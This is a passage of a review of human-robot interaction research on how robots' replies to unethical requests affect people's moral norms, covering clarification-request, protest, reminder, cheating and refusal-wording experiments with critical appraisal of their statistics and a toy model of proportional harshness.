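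The method deals only with uncertainty about which object a phrase refers to. "Can you punch Shaun?" could be a request or a question about the robot's abilities, and speech recognition may confuse "brake" with "break". The method could cover such cases if the earlier parts of the software passed on several possible meanings instead of only the most likely one. A very vague request, such as "Take the thing to the place", is harder because it might have hundreds of meanings, too many for the robot to simulate quickly or list in a reply that anyone would want to hear.

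### The same request with two replies

Jackson and Williams evaluated the method with an experiment that also bears on the earlier results. This time, both groups heard the same human request, and only the robot's reply differed. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* reports data from 80 people, each of whom watched one of two videos. In both, a person arrives at an empty office, decides that working alone deserves a bonus, and asks Pepper to steal the cash box. In one video, Pepper asks whether to steal the green one or the red one. In the other, it says that it cannot steal either because "'steal' is forbidden action".

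Participants gave their ratings once, after the video. Compared with those who heard the question, those who heard the refusal thought it less permissible for the robot to do as the person asked (Bayes factor 18.7). They were also less likely to think the robot would consider it permissible (Bayes factor 12,924). Despite the clumsy wording of the refusal, they rated the robot as more intelligent (798) and its reply as more appropriate (7,691).

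Both groups heard the same request, so the difference in their own moral views must be due to the robot's reply. But the experiment doesn't show that the question weakened the norm against stealing, because the refusal may have strengthened it while the question did nothing. Jackson and Williams allow for this when they conclude that their method reinforced the norm "or at least avoided weakening" it. A third group that heard the request and no reply would have shown which of these happened. People already know that stealing is wrong without a robot telling them, which is some reason to suspect that the question caused part of the difference.

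The evidence on people's own views is also weaker than the other figures suggest. Jackson and Williams used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction. The two-tailed tests they used in the 2019 study would have given a Bayes factor about half as large, roughly 9. The very large figure for the robot's view mostly shows that people had listened, since Pepper had just told one group that stealing was forbidden.

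The video with the question also ends before the person chooses a cash box. A robot with the old software would have refused at that point. Jackson and Williams doubt that showing the refusal would have removed the difference between the groups, because refusing to steal one box does not imply refusing to steal the other. But they have not tested this, and their earlier experiments also stopped at the robot's question. The harm measured in all these experiments may therefore be greater than the harm a complete conversation would do.

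Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, varied both the request and the reply. Fifty-eight people watched videos in which Pepper teaches two students to play Battleship. When one student leaves the room, the other asks Pepper either for a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper either asks whether the student should be asking for this or says outright that it is wrong. Each participant saw all four combinations.

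Jackson and colleagues expected the blunter reply to make people see the act as less permissible, but the data did not support this. Ratings of permissibility depended heavily on the request, and the data were about five times more probable if the reply made no difference than if it did. But both replies were objections, so this experiment cannot show what happens when a robot seems willing to help. It does suggest that people don't adjust their moral views every time a robot changes its wording. Jackson and colleagues also mention unpublished experiments in which people rated the same two requests without seeing a reply, so it would have been easy to add a group that saw no reply to the cash box study.

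No independent group is known to have replicated these results. The three experiments in which ratings rose came from one laboratory and had 165 participants in total, all Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. In 2025, Hanson and colleagues, including Williams, cited Jackson and Williams as having shown the weakening of norms, but the 2025 experiment was about the reasons people want a robot to give when it refuses.

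Another laboratory could test the result cheaply. Three groups would hear the same request to knock over a computer, followed by the robot's question, a refusal or silence. If the question raised ratings by half a standard deviation compared with silence, half the effect found in 2019, a standard significance test would have an 80% chance of detecting it with about 64 people in each group.

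## Experiments in which robots tried to strengthen norms

The duty to speak up is based on the assumption that a robot's words can also strengthen a norm. Researchers have tested this with robots that protested an order, reminded people of an obligation or advised them not to cheat. Most of these experiments measured what people did in the next few minutes. The experiments provide less evidence that robots can shape norms than the studies of robots' questions do.

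### Robots that protest

In the earliest of these experiments, robots objected to orders. *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2012) reported first results in which a robot's verbal protests and displays of emotion promoted ethical behaviour in the people dealing with it. This could matter because, as Briggs and Scheutz explain in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (2014), a robot that can reason about ethics will sooner or later disagree with its operator about an order, and ideally it would then talk the operator out of it.

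Later experiments examined what made people heed a robot's protest. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) compared a small humanoid robot with one that did not look human. In the initial results, the robot's appearance made no significant difference to how people reacted to its protest. All these robots had spoken aloud, so people might have responded to the voice rather than the objection. *When Robots Object*, by Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, examined this possibility and reported evidence that a protest in words is useful even if the robot does not speak it.

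A robot's protest has advantages over other moral remarks. It concerns a single act, it comes while the person giving the order can still change her mind, and she needs the robot to carry out the order. But she may withdraw the order because she feels sorry for a robot that seems distressed, or because she suspects it has noticed a fault. In either case, she could give the same order the next day without thinking it wrong. These experiments therefore provide better evidence about whether a robot can stop an act than about whether it can strengthen a norm.

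### A reminder between two counting tasks

Wen and colleagues tested a milder remark, a robot's reminder of a duty halfway through a dull job. They ran four online experiments with Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. NAO, a small humanoid robot, appeared on video as the experimenter and asked participants to count every "a", "an" and "the" in a passage from an 1847 book about trades. Participants then watched a second video of the robot and counted the same words in another passage. *Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) had already reported briefly on the same 316 participants, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

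What the robot said in the second video depended on the group:

- The norm-based message was "you are obligated to provide high quality data if you are to accept payment".
- The role-based message was "a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing high quality data".
- In the neutral message, the robot thanked participants and asked them to continue.

Both moral messages ended by telling participants to find all the articles in the text. The norm was that crowdworkers should pay attention to the work they are paid for. Wen and colleagues chose it because crowdworkers in their earlier studies had said they took their jobs seriously. The researchers predicted that both messages would help, and that the norm-based one would help more in such a short session. The role-based message draws on Confucian role ethics, and they expected it to have more effect in the long run because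 people have to work out for themselves what a role requires.

They measured counting errors and the time spent on each passage, and gave participants a 21-item survey based on the theory of planned behaviour, which explains behaviour through people's intentions, attitudes, perceived norms and perceived control. The items about norms are close to Bicchieri's two expectations. One is about whether people who matter to the participant approve of doing a paid job as well as possible, and another is about whether most coworkers work that way.

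Answering the survey's 21 questions about doing a job well may make participants count more carefully before the robot has said anything about duty. But if they take the survey only at the end, researchers cannot tell how their answers have changed. Wen and colleagues therefore varied when participants took the survey, following a design that Richard Solomon published in 1949. Participants in all four experiments took it after the robot's message, and those in Experiments 1 and 2 also took it at the start. Within each pair (1 and 2, 3 and 4), the post-message survey came before the second counting task in one experiment and after it in the other.

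The table gives the Bayes factors for a difference between the three messages. Values above 3 favour a difference and values below 1/3 favour no difference.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 55 | 48 | 108 | 105 |
| Survey at the start | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Order after the message | Survey, task | Task, survey | Task, survey | Survey, task |
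| Change in counting errors | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.11 | **15.1** |
| Change in time spent | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Change in direct attitude | 0.48 | **3.1** | – | – |
| Change in indirect attitude | 0.77 | 0.19 | – | – |
| Change in perceived norm strength | 0.24 | 0.31 | – | – |
| Change in intention | 0.29 | 0.37 | – | – |

Direct attitude is how good or pleasant people think it is to do a paid job well. Indirect attitude comes from the results they expect, such as a sense of satisfaction, and how much they value those results.

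Of the 16 tests, eight give evidence for no difference, six are inconclusive and two give evidence for a difference. Both differences involve the role-based message, although Wen and colleagues had expected the norm-based one to do better. In Experiment 4, participants who heard the role-based message made an average of 4.3 fewer errors on the second passage than on the first, while errors rose slightly in the other two groups. All three groups finished the second passage about a minute and a half faster than the first, so the role-based group did not reduce its errors by taking more time.

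### Reflection, practice or chance

Wen and colleagues think role-based language works when people can reflect on it or put it into practice. In Experiment 4, the survey came between the message and the second passage, and it may have led people to think about their role. In Experiment 2, participants could act on the message by counting again before they answered questions about their attitudes. This explanation fits the Confucian view that moral growth requires both reflection and practice.

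However, the survey also came between the message and the second passage in Experiment 1, where the messages had no clear effect on errors. Wen and colleagues suggest that the first survey had already made these participants more careful, which left less room for improvement. That is possible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, with 16 tests, some positive results could be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the published averages, if the messages made no difference, a result as strong as the one for errors in Experiment 4 would occur in about 0.2% of tests, and at least once in about 3% of sets of 16 independent tests. For the attitude result, the figures are about 2% and 27%. Chance is therefore a good explanation of the attitude result but a weaker one of the result for errors.

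The attitude result has other weaknesses. The averages for Experiments 1 and 2 seem to be swapped in the paper's appendix, since only the figures listed under Experiment 1 match the text's description of Experiment 2. By those figures, direct attitudes fell by 6.5 points in the neutral group and 7.3 in the norm-based group, and rose by 2.1 in the role-based group. The role-based group had only 16 people, and the rise is small enough that their true average may not have changed. The message may have prevented a decline without improving anyone's attitude. On one item, participants rated how pleasant it is to do a paid job well, so the decline in the other groups could also reflect boredom after counting articles twice.

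The result for errors may have come from the survey repeating the robot's point, rather than from reflection. Eighteen of the survey's 21 items mention being paid to do a job, and the role-based message told people that they were paid participants. In Experiment 4, the group given that message therefore read its point repeatedly just before the second passage. Wen and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. The survey alone was not enough, since the other two groups also took it and did not improve.

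The reflection explanation also depends on the role-based message having worked in Experiment 4 but not in Experiment 3, where the second passage came straight after the message. Compared with the neutral message, the role-based message reduced errors by about 4.7 in Experiment 4 and 1.7 in Experiment 3, but the difference between these effects could easily be due to chance. Munger's comparison of Twitter accounts had the same problem.

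A simpler reading is that the role-based message helped a little in every experiment. Wen and colleagues do not combine their experiments, but combining them gives about 3.5 fewer errors with the role-based message than with the neutral one (95% interval roughly 1.5 to 5.5). The same calculation gives no effect for the norm-based message. However, Experiment 4 contributes about half of the weight. Without it, the estimate for the role-based message falls to about 2.3 fewer errors, with an interval from 5.1 fewer to 0.4 more.

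Two decisions about the data add to the uncertainty. Wen and colleagues excluded 28 people who had finished the tasks in under 45 seconds or given wildly wrong counts. This is normal practice in online research, but here it removed the people who had most clearly broken the norm under study. If a message had made careless workers careful, the effect would have appeared among them. Wen and colleagues also left out the survey answers from Experiments 3 and 4 because there was no earlier survey to compare them with. They could still have compared the answers across the three groups, since people were assigned to them at random. The finding that perceived norms did not change therefore rests on 103 people, although another 213 had answered the same questions.

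### A second study of reflection

A follow-up by Wen, Kim and colleagues, *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*, tested the reflection account more directly. They recruited 119 people for the same counting task and showed each of them either the norm-based or the role-based message. Half then went straight to the second passage. The other half first wrote what they thought about the robot's words, and then how convincing they had found them and why. They had to spend at least three minutes on each answer and write at least 300 characters.

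Those who wrote about the message made 3.6 fewer errors on the second passage than on the first, while the others made 0.2 fewer, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations (Bayes factor 34.8). The data favoured no difference between the two messages (Bayes factor 0.19) and an equal benefit from reflection after either one (0.26). The apparent advantage of role-based language in the earlier experiments did not appear when the exercise no longer repeated the role-based wording. This would be expected if the survey's wording had produced that advantage, but chance could also explain it.

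Wen and colleagues conclude that opportunities to reflect are "critical to the success of robotic moral interventions". But every participant heard a moral message, so the study cannot show that the message contributed to the improvement. Six minutes away from counting may have rested people's eyes. Having to write two careful answers also gives participants reason to think that the researchers care about quality and may check their work. A comparison group that spent the same time writing about the hatter's trade would have shown whether the topic of reflection mattered.

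Participants' written responses also cast doubt on the idea that role-based language makes people think harder. They wrote more after the norm-based message (Bayes factor 5.9), though the evidence that they also used more verbs associated with reflection was inconclusive. Participants who heard the role-based message used more role-related words (about two per person, compared with 0.6 after the norm-based message), but they may simply have been repeating the robot's vocabulary, as people often do when asked to comment on a sentence.

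### Advice against cheating

In *Robots as Moral Advisors*, Kim, Wen and colleagues tested whether people would be honest when they could earn more by lying and no one would find out. Participants rolled a virtual die on another website and reported their first roll. A one paid 10 cents, each higher number up to five paid 20 cents more than the last, and a six paid nothing. The researchers could not see anyone's roll, but if the die was fair and everyone was honest, about 17% of each group would report a five.

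Before participants rolled the die, a NAO on video gave three of the four groups a piece of advice. The analysis covers 199 people.

| Advice | What the robot said | Share who claimed a five |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35% |
| Rule | "cheating to maximize your bonus is morally wrong behavior" | 38% |
| Identity | "cheating to maximize your bonus will make you a cheater" | 48% |
| Role | "a good MTurk community member would not cheat to maximize their bonus" | 43% |

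People lied in all four groups. Overall, an estimated 29% of those who had not rolled a five claimed one anyway. None of the three kinds of advice reduced lying. All three groups that received advice claimed more fives than the group that received none, but these differences were not statistically significant.

The groups were too small to support a firm conclusion. Even if one kind of advice had made everyone completely honest, a comparison with the group that received no advice would have had less than a 60% chance of detecting the effect. The no-advice group had also heard something close to a moral appeal. In the instructions, the robot told everyone that the next participant would have to share the same 90 cents, so anyone who cheated would leave less money for that person. The experiment therefore tested whether adding one sentence of advice to this warning makes any difference.

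A larger set of studies makes the negative result more convincing. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023) report three studies with a total of 1,693 participants, in which the advice again appealed to a rule, an identity or a role. They found no evidence that a robot's advice deterred cheating, even when they introduced the robot as having moral capacities. This is also further evidence against a general advantage for role-based language, which may have affected counting but did not make people give up money.

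People who credited the robot with more moral capacity were more likely to cheat. Kim and colleagues interpret this as reactance, the resistance that Munger saw in some replies to his rebukes. If they are right, making a robot seem more morally competent could make people less willing to do as it says. But the finding is a correlation, and the influence may run in the other direction. Someone who already intends to cheat may feel that the robot can tell, and so credit it with more moral understanding.

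It is harder to say how much of the failure was due to using a robot. *Robots as Moral Advisors* had no group that received the same advice from a person, and a human stranger reciting one sentence on video might not have deterred anyone either. The participants could not argue with the robot, and their rolls would stay hidden from it. They also would not have to deal with it again, and having to deal with each other again seemed to matter in the studies of human groups.

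### Three months with a robot adviser

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports a study in which 62 US military cadets worked repeatedly with the same assistant on command-and-control exercises over three months. The assistant gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. It was a Furhat robot, which has a lifelike face on a white base, for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

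At the end, the cadets judged an imaginary wartime dilemma on a five-point scale, from sacrificing all the soldiers and saving all the civilians to the reverse. They first answered without advice. Then they read a recommendation from their assistant to minimise total deaths, which here meant sacrificing civilians to save soldiers, and answered again. Finally, they read the opposite recommendation, to minimise civilian deaths, and answered a third time.

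After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant. These shares are almost identical, but there were so few cadets that the true difference could be as large as 25 percentage points in either direction. Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer, 28 changed it again after the second recommendation. Of those 30, 16 ended with their original answer and 14 with a different one.

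The study suggests that a familiar robot can influence moral judgements about as much as a familiar person can. However, every cadet received advice, so it is unclear how many would have changed their answers just because they were asked the same question three times. The assistant also gave its recommendations in writing, so the robot's presence mattered only through the months beforehand. The dilemma was imaginary, and both of its considerations were serious. Advice may have more influence on such a choice than on a decision about cheating, where most people already know what is right.

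The second recommendation is more relevant to strengthening a norm, because it asked cadets to give more weight to protecting civilians. Nearly all the cadets who had changed their position after the first recommendation changed it again after the second. Either they took both arguments seriously or they followed whatever they had read last.

### Behaviour, attitudes and lasting norms

The best-supported result on behaviour is that people count more carefully after writing for several minutes about a robot's reminder. It is not known whether the reminder itself contributes to this effect. A single remark without the writing had no reliable effect on counting or cheating. The evidence on attitudes is even weaker. It consists mainly of one small result from Experiment 2 and the responses of cadets who changed their answers twice in quick succession.

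Perceived norms did not change, although in the studies of human groups they changed more readily than private beliefs. This may be because the NAO, unlike the students who spoke out against harassment, did not belong to the group whose norm was in question, and it said nothing about how other crowdworkers behave. Participants answered survey questions about their employers, coworkers and people important to them, and one sentence from a robot gave them little reason to think differently about any of these people.

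It is too early to conclude that robots weaken norms more easily than they strengthen them. In the experiments on weakening, people rated how permissible an act was, whereas the experiments on counting and cheating mainly measured what people did. Participants in the die game might have come to see cheating as less permissible after the robot's advice but cheated anyway. The robot's refusal in the cash box study may also have strengthened the norm against stealing.

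No experiment has yet tested whether a norm can outlast the session. The cadets spent three months with their assistants, but they gave all three judgements in one survey. The counting experiments also took place in a single sitting, so Wen and colleagues have yet to test their prediction that role-based language has more effect in the long run. A better test would place robots in real teams whose members are tempted to take the same shortcut, such as skipping a safety check. In half of the teams, the robot would object in front of everyone when somebody proposed the shortcut. A week later, researchers would ask the members what they expect of one another and record whether they still do the check when the robot is absent.

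## What people want a robot to say when it refuses or objects

Most research on how a robot should object, for example to a skipped safety check, asks people to judge the robot's wording. Participants watch or take part in a short exchange, then rate the robot's reply or pick the one they like best from several. Their answers show which replies people prefer and find appropriate, but not whether those replies change a norm. Designers still need to know what people prefer, because people may switch off a robot that keeps offending them.

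### Face threat and proportionality

Researchers describe how harsh a reply is using Brown and Levinson's 1987 theory of politeness. In this theory, *face* is the public self-image that people want to protect. They want others to approve of them (positive face) and to leave them free to act (negative face). An order threatens the negative face of the person who receives it. Refusing an order on moral grounds threatens the positive face of the person who gave it, because it implies that what she wanted was wrong. The severity of the threat also depends on the two people's relative power, how well they know each other and how much the speaker is asking for.

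A reply is proportional if its face threat matches the severity of the violation. Jackson and colleagues tested whether people want proportional replies in a study built around the game Battleship. A student asks Pepper either for a hint or to check an absent student's wallet for money. The soft reply to the second request was "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?" The harsh reply was "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" The soft reply threatens the student's face less because it leaves her to conclude for herself that the request is wrong.

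Participants rated the harshness of each reply on a scale from "not enough" to "too much". The table gives their judgements, with Bayes factors in brackets.

| Request | Soft reply | Harsh reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (a hint) | About right (1.4) | Too harsh (about 88,850) |
| Severe (the wallet) | Not harsh enough (2.7) | About right (3.0) |

All four results go in the direction that proportionality predicts, but only one is strong. The other three are inconclusive, with Bayes factors below 3 before rounding. Likeability ratings clearly fell only after Pepper scolded the student for requesting a hint (Bayes factor 96). The study therefore gives good evidence that people dislike a robot that scolds them over something small, but little evidence that they mind one that is too gentle about something serious.

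Jackson and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure should choose the softer reply. That makes sense if the aim is to keep the robot popular, but it is riskier for upholding a norm because, as they also point out, a very polite refusal of a flagrantly immoral request may imply approval.

### Blunt, friendly, formal and vague replies

People have many ways of softening criticism, and some of them may sound odd coming from a robot. In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) compared four kinds of reply. They asked 31 people from their university to play Riley, who is building a circuit with a colleague called Sam and a Furhat robot. While Sam is out of the room, Riley asks the robot to do one of four things: hand over the code Sam needs to collect his pay, take five minutes off the team's recorded time, agree that Sam is unqualified, or pretend not to recognise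 Sam when he returns.

The robot answered in one of four ways, each based on a strategy from politeness theory:

- Blunt ("bald on record"): "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable."
- Friendly ("positive politeness"): the robot calls Riley "friend", guesses that Riley is impatient for Sam to return, and asks, "aren't you trying to get us written up today?"
- Formal ("negative politeness"): the robot apologises and says that it has a duty to remind Riley that "on this team, we don't ask such things".
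- Vague ("off record"): "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say."

Each participant went through all 16 combinations of request and reply. Mott, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, then repeated the experiment online with 200 people, almost all North American. These participants watched videos instead of playing Riley, and each saw only four combinations. In both studies, people rated how appropriate each reply was and how likely it was to deal effectively with the request. The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, where higher is better.

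| Reply | Appropriate, 2024 | Appropriate, 2026 | Effective, 2024 | Effective, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Friendly | 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Formal | 5.9 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Vague | 4.6 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

In both studies, the blunt and formal replies did better than the friendly and vague ones on both measures. Mott and colleagues suggest that familiar language may seem insincere from a robot because it has no real friendship to appeal to. They add that direct language may represent a robot more accurately, since teasing and endearments imply feelings it does not have.

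A simpler explanation is that the friendly and vague replies never actually refuse or say that the request breaks a rule. One participant in the larger study complained that the robot "didn't even give a yes or no". Each strategy also had only one wording, which the robot used for all four requests. People might have liked a friendly reply that refused clearly, such as "Sorry, friend, but I'm not doing that to Sam." The studies show that these two indirect replies were unpopular, but they don't show that people object to warmth in a robot's refusal.

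### Is a proportional reply the most appropriate one?

Mott and colleagues also asked participants to rate each reply from 1 (far too polite for the request) to 7 (far too harsh), with 4 as a perfect match. In the 2024 study, the blunt reply averaged 4.0. The others averaged between 2.8 and 3.3, so people thought them too polite. Ratings also depended on the request. Participants found replies to the request for Sam's pay code too polite on average, while replies to the proposed prank were close to a match.

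People do seem to notice whether a reply is proportionate to the request. The researchers had predicted that a harsh reply would best suit a serious request and a soft reply a minor one. They concluded that the data did not support this, because the effect of the reply did not depend on the request. However, that is the expected result on a scale with the ideal score in the middle. If people compare harshness with severity, a more serious request should make every reply seem softer by about the same amount. Jackson and colleagues found the same pattern in their harshness ratings and counted it as support for proportionality. Adding the two effects together would give the blunt reply a score of about 3.5 for the pay code, which is slightly too polite, and about 4.7 for the prank, which is slightly too harsh.

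People do not always prefer a reply that is in proportion to the offence, though. In both studies, they found the formal reply the most appropriate, even though they also found it the most out of proportion, because it was too polite. In the 2024 study, the blunt reply to the remark about Sam's competence was almost exactly in proportion by the same calculation, but participants rated it 4.5 for appropriateness, compared with 5.7 for the formal reply. They may have thought that Riley deserved a harsh answer but that it was not a robot's place to give one.

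Mott and colleagues call their recommendation *bounded proportionality*. A robot should still be harsher about more serious violations, but it should use only direct and formal language. It would use only two of the four replies, the blunt one when the violation has material consequences, such as lost pay, and the formal one when the harm is mainly to someone's feelings. In the 2024 study, participants found the formal reply more appropriate than the blunt one for the remark about Sam (Bayes factor 27) and for the prank (5), but not for the pay code (0.3).

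The larger study supports the "bounded" part of bounded proportionality better than the "proportionality" part. It confirms that people prefer the two direct replies. But it found evidence that a reply's effectiveness did not depend on the request (Bayes factor 0.12), and the evidence on appropriateness was inconclusive (1.3). Mott and colleagues take this to mean that people prefer bounded proportionality whatever the violation. But the result also removes much of the reason for switching between the two replies. On average, participants found the formal reply more appropriate than the blunt one (4.4) and about equally effective (0.11), so a robot that always gave the formal reply would have done at least as well overall as one that switched.

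All four violations were requests, and nobody was actually going to lose pay. Mott and colleagues think harshness would matter more with a wider range of offences, from sneezing loudly to slapping someone. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

### Which reasons to give

A robot often has more than one reason to refuse a request. Hanson and colleagues asked people which reasons they wanted to hear when an act was both wrong and difficult for the robot. In their videos, a person asks a NAO robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person named Gabbie. The three actions differ in how difficult they are for a NAO. The cup is empty or holds water or hot coffee, which affects how wrong the act is.

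Each of the 97 participants saw three of these requests. After each one, they watched four refusals and chose the one they preferred, making 291 choices in total.

| What the robot said after "I cannot do that" | Choices |
|---|---|
| Moral reason only (the act would harm Gabbie and be "really wrong") | 132 |
| Moral reason and inability | 126 |
| Inability only (its chance of failing to hit her) | 13 |
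| No reason | 20 |

Almost nine in ten choices included the moral reason. Participants chose both reasons equally often whether the cup was empty or held water or coffee (42 times each), and how hard the throw was made no clear difference either. Hanson and colleagues had thought that people might instead want whichever reason was stronger, so that a robot would mention its weak arms when the throw was impossible and the cup was empty.

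People's explanations show why they disagreed about whether the robot should mention its inability. Some thought it weakened the moral point, and one wrote that the robot's throwing ability "should not be the decisive factor". Others wanted to know what the robot could do in case they needed it to throw something. A few thought the person would stop insisting if the robot said it couldn't do it anyway. That might work once, but the person would learn to look for a stronger robot.

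Hanson and colleagues recommend that robots always give the moral reason and mention inability selectively. The first recommendation has good support, at least for acts as plainly wrong as these. Even with an empty cup, participants rated the request's wrongness at 4.7 out of 7 on average. The second is hard to apply because the experiment did not identify any situation in which people wanted to hear about inability more. Some kinds of people may want to hear about it more than others do, a possibility Hanson and colleagues leave for future work. Participants had also read about the robot's limits beforehand, so they had less use for the information than someone who had just met a NAO.

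### What people think a rebuke is for

In a 2023 survey, Mott and Williams asked people why they preferred one reply to another, which ratings and choices alone do not show. The survey appears as a chapter in Mott's doctoral thesis, *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts* (2024). Forty people imagined their first day as the "Robot Behavior Designer" for a team of humans and robots. They watched a video in which a man named Lucas answers a question from the robot Pepper with a sexist remark. Participants chose the best and worst of several replies, which included an apology, a counterattack and a reasoned argument, and explained their choices. They then criticised other replies that the researchers had deliberately made too soft or too harsh.

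Participants of different ages and professions largely agreed that a rebuke should teach the offender something, which is close to Fricker's view that blame should bring wrongdoers to see what they did wrong. A 37-year-old man objected that harsh criticism "is just going to end the conversation instead of getting at the why". Participants also thought about bystanders. One man wrote that if Pepper apologises for upsetting Lucas, women on the team will conclude that the remark was acceptable. He was describing accommodation without using the term, since Pepper's apology makes sense only if Pepper had done something wrong.

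Some participants would accept a harsh reply when the offender could not be taught, or when the reply would protect someone's dignity. A 28-year-old woman thought a counterattack at least "supports other women who may be in the group". These participants judged how harsh a reply should be by what it could still achieve and for whom, as well as by how severe the remark was.

They disagreed about whether a robot should rebuke anyone. Some thought every member of a team shares the duty to speak up, while others thought it belongs to leaders. Those who expected robots to behave like human colleagues tended to apply their view to robots too. But one man who thought everyone should speak up made an exception for robots, because someone who has paid for a robot "wouldn't want that robot to challenge your thoughts and beliefs".

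The survey took about 15 minutes and did not allow for follow-up questions. Some of the replies were meant to be bad, so participants' agreement that they were bad is weak evidence. Their reasons are more informative, but they only explain why participants disliked certain replies to sexism. People might not expect a robot to teach them anything when they ask it for a hint in a game.

### Sexist abuse and expected politeness

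A robot designed to be as polite as people expect may also reproduce their prejudices. *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, by Winkle, Jackson and colleagues, cites an American study by Jackson and others in which people found it more acceptable for a male robot to refuse a command than for a female-presenting one. One woman in Mott and Williams's survey predicted that people would see the same reply as more aggressive from Pepper, which they tend to see as a woman, than from the more masculine NAO. A designer who adjusted replies until people found them equally acceptable would therefore make the female-presenting robot more deferential. A 2019 UNESCO report warned that female-voiced assistants that put up with abuse spread the idea that women should too.

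Winkle and colleagues tested how people respond when a robot breaks this expectation. In their videos, a female-presenting Furhat robot encourages two young people to study robotics and says that the future is "too important to be left to men". The young man tells it to shut up and says that girls belong in the kitchen. The robot then refuses to engage, argues with him or attacks him back. In the original 2021 study, with Swedish schoolchildren, both arguing and attacking made the robot more credible to girls, and neither affected its credibility with boys. The argument may also have reduced the boys' gender bias. Few studies of robots' replies suggest a change in attitudes as well as a preference.

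The follow-up involved 225 adults from universities in Sweden, the United States and Japan. Winkle and colleagues chose these countries because they differ in gender equality and politeness norms. They report that breaking gender norms made the robot more credible in all three countries, whatever the participant's gender or earlier bias. This suggests that a female-presenting robot does not have to be meek to be taken seriously.

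The comparison between countries is less secure. With three countries and three replies, the study had only about 25 people for each combination, so it could have missed moderate differences. The American participants were more often engineers, and the Japanese participants were more often social scientists. People in Japan also watched Swedish actors dubbed into English with Japanese subtitles, so they may have applied the norms they associate with foreigners rather than their own.

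A Korean study by Chin and others found, by contrast, that people who had abused a conversational agent felt the most guilt when it gave empathetic replies, most of which were apologetic. Winkle and colleagues object that the study looked only at the abusers and not at what onlookers learn when a female-presenting agent apologises for being insulted. An apology might shame the person who gave the insult and also lead onlookers to think the insult was acceptable.

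### From preferences to a procedure

A robot's software can use these findings in three steps:

1. *Detect the violation.* The robot checks every act that the speaker might mean against its rules before it says anything, as in Jackson and Williams's method for clarification requests.
2. *Choose the reasons.* The robot decides which of the rules and limits that stand in the way it should mention.
3. *Set the harshness.* The robot picks a wording whose face threat suits the violation and the people present.

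Designers have tried several approaches to the second step. In an example from Hanson and colleagues, Alice has forgotten her computer and tells Pepper to bring her Bob's backpack so she can try to guess the password to his laptop. Pepper's arm motors are too weak for the backpack, and it would also be wrong to help her break into the laptop. Some systems state every reason they find. Another looks for a set of requirements that cannot all hold at once, such as obeying Alice and respecting Bob's privacy, and builds a single reason from it. Systems that explain practical failures often choose the explanation that is shortest or quickest to find, which could lead Pepper to mention only its motors. Participants' choices in the cup study suggest a simple correction. Designers could label each constraint as moral or practical and have the robot always mention the moral ones.

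A robot's moral reason can also appeal to either a rule or a social role. In 2022, Wen, Han and Williams described a generator that bases its replies on roles. It needs information about who holds which role and what each role requires. In the Battleship game, for example, Pepper is the students' teacher, so it could say that a good teacher would not go through a student's wallet. According to Hanson and colleagues, this work showed that whether people prefer role-based or rule-based reasons depends on the context. Role-based wording showed no reliable advantage in the experiments on counting and cheating, so a designer might choose it because it suits the relationship, but not because it is more likely to change what people do.

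### Why proportionality is hard to compute

The third step needs a way to calculate how harsh a reply should be. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, argue that a reply that is too harsh or too mild can damage people's rapport with a robot and make communication less effective. A robot should therefore weigh the good moral influence its reply could have against the social harm it could do.

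A toy model shows how a robot could weigh the moral value of a harsh reply against the damage to the relationship. Let *s* be the severity of the violation and *h* the harshness of the reply, both between 0 and 1. Suppose that the reply's moral value is *s* × *h*, so that harshness achieves more when the wrong is greater. Suppose also that the damage to the relationship is *kh*²/2, where *k* measures how damaging it is to offend this person, so that each extra bit of harshness hurts more than the last. The robot should choose the *h* that maximizes *sh* − *kh*²/2, which is *h* = *s*/*k*, so the best harshness is proportional to the severity. If *k* is 1, a request with a severity of 0.8, such as looking in the wallet, should get a reply with a harshness of 0.8, and a request for a hint, with a severity of 0.2, should get one of 0.2.

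The robot may also have misunderstood the request. If it is only 50% sure that the student meant the wallet, the expected moral value is half as large and the best harshness falls to 0.4. Even this may be too harsh, because the model leaves out the extra harm of accusing an innocent person.

Each part of the formula raises a difficult question. The first term assumes that a harsher reply always has more influence, but people in Mott and Williams's survey thought an attack would end the conversation, and Munger's experiment suggests that some rebukes make offenders worse. The term also leaves out bystanders. If an offender can't be taught, the reply has no influence on him, so under the formula the robot should not be harsh at all. Yet some participants wanted the robot to be harsher in this case, for the sake of the other people listening. A better model would need a separate value for each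 listener, and the robot would have to estimate how each would react.

The value of *k* depends on culture, power, gender and how well people know each other. If designers estimate *k* from people's ratings, they will find that a female-presenting robot offends people more easily. The formula will then make that robot's replies softer, which builds the prejudice into the software. To avoid this, designers have to decide on moral grounds, not from the ratings, which of people's expectations the robot should ignore.

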